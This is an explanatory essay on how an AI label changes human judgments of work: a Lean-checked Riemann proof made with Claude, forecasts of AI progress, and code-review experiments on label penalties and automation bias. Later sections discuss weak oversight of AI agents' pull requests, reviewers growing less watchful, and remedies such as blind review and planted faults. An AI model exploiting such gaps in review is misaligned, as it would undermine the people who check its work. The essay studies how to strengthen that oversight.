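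Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* argues that new concepts were always mathematicians' real contribution, but that theorems earned the jobs and prizes. Rewarding theorems worked because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. If AI can solve such problems without giving people an idea they can use, a solution becomes weaker evidence of progress in understanding, even though that progress is still the goal.

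The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, shows that a proof can be verified and still be unreadable. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026, that he had proved it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

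Anyone can now be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why, but the work did contain ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting in an easier area of mathematics and steering the search toward one where two ideas might be combined. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof.

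The medalists' position is therefore better described as an old distinction that has become more important, rather than a changed standard. They would be applying a double standard if they praised an equally unreadable proof by a person as a triumph of understanding. They also didn't claim that AI is bad at mathematics, so it would be a mistake to use their statement as evidence of that.

Mathematicians are drawing a similar distinction when they evaluate papers. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging on editorial boards that journals should judge the mathematics and not AI's contribution to it. But hiring committees have long treated publications as a sign of the author's ability, and for that purpose AI's contribution matters.

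Forecasters can guard against shifting standards by writing down their criterion in advance. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay published on Schneier on Security before the September results, said that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. This standard is higher than producing a correct proof, but it is fair because it was already public. Anyone who accepted it before the results should accept a success that meets it, although experts may need to study the Riemann proof for some time before they can agree on whether it does.

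### How much a label discount could delay a forecast

A rating penalty could affect a capability forecast. Suppose the quality of an AI's work rises by 10 points a year on a 100-point scale, and a score of 70 counts as success. If judges take off 6%, about the average penalty for creative writing, because they know an AI did the work, the work must deserve 74.5 points (70 / 0.94) to receive a 70. The extra 4.5 points would delay success by about five months.

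| True improvement per year | Delay caused by a 6% discount |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 10.7 months |
| 10 points | 5.4 months |
| 20 points | 2.7 months |

A five-month delay matters a lot in a forecast for next year but very little in one for 2040. The discount also matters less if AI improves faster.

The calculation assumes that the discount stays the same. If it disappeared over a year in which the true score rose from 70 to 80, the judges' scores would rise from 65.8 to 80. An observer would see a gain of 14.2 points and might forecast too much progress for the following year. Nobody has measured such a discount in expert ratings of AI capabilities, and the penalty for stories may not carry over to them.

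The discount doesn't affect automatically scored tests, because a program that runs the AI's code or compares its answer with the correct one gives the same score whoever did the work. People still choose the tests and decide what a high score would mean for the AI's performance outside them.

### How forecasts have turned out

Many of the best-known AI benchmarks use automatic scoring, so past forecasts can show, without human judges, whether people underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened.

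| Measure | At time of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
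| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the forecasters had given a 30% chance.

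These forecasters weren't typical. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Those who expected the machines by 2030 predicted the year ahead about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project that asks experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of Americans' working hours by then, compared with the public's forecast of 10%.

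Within weeks, an AI model nearly reached one of the panel's later forecasts for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. The survey asked about the longest software tasks an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the testing organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

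The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the average forecast rose modestly in both groups, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among forecasters with strong records.

### A 60% forecast and an early success

The panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The Riemann proof met the condition 14 years early, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came even sooner.

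A 60% forecast means that the event is more likely than not, so the fact that it happened does not show that the experts were wrong. To find out whether someone's 60% forecasts are too low, researchers need to collect many of them and check whether about 60% come true. The two proofs hardly count as separate tests, because both depended on the same burst of progress in AI mathematics.

The early date is some evidence that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. They didn't forecast each year separately, but we can make a rough estimate. If the chance of success is the same every year and the total over the 15 years from mid-2025 is 60%, the chance of a success by September 2026 is about 7%.

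| Chance given for 2040 | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 81% | 12% |

Events with a 7% chance happen often enough that this one can't refute the median forecast. But it was about four times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under a forecast of 30%, so it should shift opinion toward the faster forecasts. An expert who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the first year even less of the probability and should be more surprised.

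### Why forecasts miss

Forecasts of AI progress have not been consistently too low, as they should be if people discounted everything AI does, and some errors have simpler explanations. Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasons and found that many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date, though correcting it would have removed only part of the error. On Cybench, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

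Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected scores to keep climbing toward the maximum because companies were competing on that benchmark, but progress slowed before scores got there. A general tendency to discount AI can't explain an overestimate, though this group may have had that tendency and been more strongly influenced by its enthusiasm.

The difference between experts' and the public's forecasts is just as hard to interpret. The public may expect less of AI because they discount its achievements, because they know less about recent ones, or because they think institutions adopt technology slowly. The last reason could affect a forecast about working hours, but it has little to do with one about a mathematics benchmark.

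None of these records isolates label bias, because all the forecasters knew they were forecasting AI. Researchers could test for it by giving forecasters several years of real benchmark scores and asking them to predict the next year's. Half would be told that the scores came from AI systems, and half would see only the label "System A" and a description of the tasks. The first group would have more relevant information, so its predictions should be more accurate. If the first group's predictions were consistently too low while the second group's were about right, the AI label would be a likely cause.

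## Professional review and oversight of AI work

Organizations that use AI rely on trained people to catch its mistakes. An AI label could make those people harsher, more careful or less careful, and most of the evidence on this comes from software engineering. An engineer submits a change to a program as a *pull request*, a page that shows the new code with a short description and the author's name. Another engineer usually reviews the change before it is added, and either approves it or asks for corrections. Some pull requests now also say whether AI helped.

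In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in total. The description of each piece said either that AI had helped write it or that it had not. The supposed author was either a Level 1 Engineer, the most junior grade, or a Principal Engineer.

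The AI label had almost no effect on reviewers' ratings of the author's competence. It lowered them by 0.034 on a scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation (95% CI −0.130 to +0.061). The paper gives the effect size as d = −0.07, although its own conversion between the two scales implies about −0.04. The label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, hiring recommendations, or the number of comments reviewers left.

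The junior title did lower ratings of the author's competence, by 0.178, and of the code's effectiveness, by 0.148. Reviewers also rated identical code as less readable and less secure. An engineer's rank is some evidence of ability, but reviewers could see directly how readable the code was, so the lower readability ratings look like bias.

The result for AI may not hold elsewhere. At this company, 97.8% of the reviewers used AI to write code at least occasionally, and the label described the work as AI-assisted, not AI-authored. Some reviewers may also have missed the label. The author's title stayed at the top of the page beside a picture, while the AI label was one sentence in the description, and the team didn't check whether each reviewer had noticed it. Some clearly had, because reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI label and 7 of 236 on the rest.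 But if only half of the reviewers noticed the label, the data would be consistent with a penalty as large as d = −0.29 among those who did.

### Do people who use AI penalize it less?

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. They rated its author 9% less competent when they thought the author had used AI, and this penalty was larger for women and older workers. The experiment was part of a study of nearly 29,000 engineers at a global technology company, according to HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*.

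Butler and colleagues report an effect size of d = −0.31, coming almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The penalty was −0.46 among these reviewers and −0.02 among those who had adopted AI. Of the engineers, 41% had adopted it.

These figures could explain why the two companies' results differ. If AI users and non-users at Microsoft behaved like those at the other company, the expected penalty would be about d = −0.03 (0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46). Even if occasional users counted as non-users, it would be about −0.11, which is also within Butler and colleagues' interval.

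That doesn't prove that using AI makes people fairer to others who use it. Engineers may avoid AI because they already have a low opinion of it. A company could test whether use has this effect by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen teams first and having all teams review labeled code a few months later.

Experiments outside software suggest that familiarity doesn't remove the penalty completely. For *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how much people trust someone who discloses using AI in tasks ranging from data analysis to creative writing. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples in which trust fell by 16% to 20%. Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work. The penalty was smaller but still present among people who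 liked technology, and frequent users of AI showed it too.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosing AI use makes someone's way of working seem less typical, which makes the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. The evidence is another mediation analysis, so it can't establish that each step causes the next. If this explanation is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal. In an article published by the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether that will happen.

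Part of the penalty may also be reasonable. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) showed people messages with or without a note that AI had helped to write them. The note made senders who thanked or apologized seem less warm, but not senders who boasted or blamed others. The researchers conclude that AI help makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether the message is kind or unkind.

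By the same logic, good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI may have written much of it, and bad code is weaker evidence of incompetence. Reviewers could then reasonably give the engineer less credit for good code, but that would not be a reason to rate the code itself lower. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the AI label on both good and bad code. If it is correct, the label should lower ratings of the engineer when the code is good and raise them, or at least not lower them, when the code is bad.

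### Spending longer on labeled code

Ratings show what reviewers think of the work, but not how they checked it. Before ChatGPT, researchers tried to observe the checking with brain scanners and eye trackers. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 computer science students 60 real pull requests and varied whether the author appeared to be a man, a woman or a machine. The students were less likely to accept changes attributed to a machine. They acknowledged a bias against machines, but not the gender differences in their decisions.

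That experiment is a poor guide to present-day review. The students lay in a scanner and had 25 seconds for each page of code, and the label described an automatic repair tool working alone. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed patches. When a patch was labeled as machine-generated, developers shifted their attention from the code to its tests.

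In a newer experiment, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 working professionals from 20 organizations review four Python files, all written by people. For some passages, some participants saw a header crediting the code to a fictitious language-model tool, while others saw the same code without the header. The header made people look longer at complex passages, adding about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage, but it made little difference on very short ones.

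The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between pauses, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, and they conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough. That conclusion may be too strong, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length but has still checked it more thoroughly.

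The extra time may also have come from the label's design, which highlighted the passage on the screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Comparing this label with an equally prominent header that gave a person's name and a description of the task would show how much of the effect came from the word "AI".

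The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't evaluate whether participants found them. Butler and colleagues also used code with planted bugs, and likewise reported ratings and numbers of comments instead of bugs found. So we can't tell from these experiments whether an AI label helps engineers catch more mistakes.

### When is a suspicious reviewer better?

A suspicious reviewer may reject more sound work along with more faulty work, as in the example about mathematical proofs. Suppose that out of 100 pieces of work, 10 are faulty and 90 are sound. The invented figures below compare an ordinary reviewer with one who is suspicious because of the AI label.

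| | Ordinary reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Faulty items missed | 4 | 2 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 9 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Share of flagged items that are faulty | 40% | 23% |
| Discrimination | 1.53 | 1.37 |

The suspicious reviewer catches two more faults but wrongly flags 18 more sound items. This reviewer is slightly worse at telling good work from bad, by the discrimination measure used for the proofs.

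The suspicious reviewer could still be the better choice. Catching two more faults is worth 18 more false alarms if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. For example, if each false alarm wastes one hour, a missed fault would have to waste more than nine.

| Cost of each missed fault | Total cost, ordinary reviewer | Total cost, suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
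| 5 hours | 29 hours | 37 hours |
| 9 hours | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| 50 hours | 209 hours | 127 hours |

A suspicious reviewer is better than an ordinary one when a fault could expose customers' medical records, but worse when the fault is a typo on an internal web page. An organization that wants dangerous changes reviewed with more suspicion should ask for this whether a person or an AI wrote them, because a missed fault does the same damage either way.

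The source could still matter if AI work contains more faults. If 30 of the 100 items were faulty, and each reviewer caught the same percentage of faults and wrongly flagged the same percentage of sound items as before, the suspicious reviewer would catch 6 more faults but raise 14 more false alarms. Suspicion would then be worthwhile if a missed fault were more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. An organization can measure from its own records whether AI work is faulty that often, though the rate may change with each new model.

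A careful reviewer who caught 8 faults and flagged only 9 sound items would be better than either, however harmful each kind of error is, but would probably need more time. The practitioners in the eye-tracking study spent more time on labeled code. This is a reason to hope that a label can produce such reviewers, but it isn't evidence that it does.

### Accepting too much

Oversight can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People may follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Automation bias can coexist with a label penalty. A reviewer may think poorly of AI code in general and still approve a particular piece because it looks fine and checking it would take an hour.

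In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

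In 2025 the team gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the trial totals behind these percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the team estimates that when the advice was incorrect, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

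The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The published counts cast doubt on this. The public sample's 1,592 trials almost exactly match the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so they probably include trials in which people had already answered correctly. Those people had no reason to switch, but the analysis would count them as rejecting the advice.

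The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing, though it may not be due to their training with AI. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in error rates remained when the team controlled for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later and may have differed in motivation.

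The AI label mattered little to either group. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. They changed them nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The cadets gave more weight to the adviser's reliability than to whether it was an AI or a human, as good overseers should if the information about reliability is accurate.

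The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. Familiarity with AI may make engineers fairer to colleagues who use it, but it could also make them less watchful if it comes with a more favorable opinion of the tools. No study has measured both effects in the same reviewers.

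### What happens in real projects

Records from public software projects show how often people review AI code, but they can't isolate the effect of the AI label, because AI and human code also differ in size, purpose and quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Pull requests with signs of AI use typically received human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit very many changes. The review rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of AI agents.

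*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI agents' pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less watchful over time, approving more and commenting less.

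For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Developers mostly say that they don't reject work just because an AI did it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents' willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain it. These answers may not predict what people actually do. In the eye-tracking study, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, but even they tended to give the labeled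 passages some extra attention.

Developers also complain that AI has moved work from authors to reviewers. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) collects online discussions in which some describe being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some teams refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines or require authors to check their own AI code first. A reviewer who resents an AI-labeled change may therefore be reacting to the hours of unpaid checking it requires, rather than assuming the code is worse. That resentment could still lead to a hurried review.

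### Remedies for over-reliance

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit code, summarizes research that tested remedies for automation bias in people. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

People who decide first can still be swayed by wrong advice, however. Everyone in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in nearly a fifth of the trials with incorrect advice. Deciding first is also hard to apply to code review, where the AI's work is the thing under review. A reviewer could write down what the change ought to do and which cases might break it before reading the code, but that takes time, and the research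 on advice doesn't show how well it would work.

### Hiding the source and revealing it later

Hiding the label while reviewers judge quality is the obvious remedy for a label penalty. Butler and colleagues note that in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, developers accepted women's changes more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible and less often when it was. Murphy-Hill, one of Butler's co-authors, has led a field experiment on code review with anonymous authors. That work concerned human authors, and no comparable trial seems to have tested whether hiding AI use helps reviewers find faults.

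Hiding the source is harder with people than with automated graders, because colleagues often know who is working on what and can recognize AI code by its style. It also takes away information that could help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose a reviewer has time to check each piece of code for either errors of logic or poor style, but not both, and that 8 of 10 faults in AI code are errors of logic, compared with 3 of 10 in human code.

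| What the reviewer does | Faults found, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Knows the source, checks AI code for logic and human code for style | 15 |
| Doesn't know the source, checks everything for logic | 11 |
| Knows the source but has the pattern backward | 5 |

Knowing the source helps reviewers only if their beliefs about it are correct. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, participants who trusted AI tended to expect untidy code with few logic errors, while those who distrusted it expected the reverse. Both groups can't be right about the same tool, so a team that reveals the source should also tell reviewers which faults that tool has produced.

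The source also matters for deciding who must fix a fault, whether to check similar work by the same tool, and whether the author understands the code well enough to maintain it. In a two-stage review, reviewers could first record their judgment of the code without knowing the source, then learn the source, look for faults typical of it, and decide who is responsible. The organization would also have a record of every judgment that changed after reviewers learned the source, and could check whether those changes were based on real faults.

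Authors would still have to declare their AI use at the start. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in someone who discloses their AI use, and lose even more when someone else exposes it. Withholding the declaration until the second stage doesn't expose the author in this way, as long as everyone knows the rule.

### Fixed criteria and planted faults

Fixed criteria might help by specifying what reviewers should check in all code, such as whether a function handles an empty file. Khojah and colleagues found that companies often tell engineers in their policies to be careful with AI code without saying how. They recommend a defined procedure but haven't tested it. A general instruction to be fair is unlikely to be enough. Asking readers to judge objective quality did not detectably reduce the penalty for AI stories, and trial judges let a label affect damages even though the law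 required them to consider only the injury. A checklist is more specific than these instructions, but reviewers can still apply it more strictly to one source than another, and it won't cover faults nobody thought to list.

An organization can test whether any of these remedies works by planting code with known faults in its reviewers' normal work, along with code it knows to be sound, and counting how many of each they flag. The faults need to resemble those that AI and people produce, and someone has to remove them before the code goes into use. Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which would be a benefit if it lasted.

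A large company could plant enough faults to test whether an AI label changes the share that reviewers catch. About 80 planted faults under each label would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 60% and catching 80%, though it would need more if the same few reviewers saw most of them. The code in the Microsoft and eye-tracking studies already contains planted faults, so a repeat of either experiment could count how many faults reviewers find with and without the AI label.
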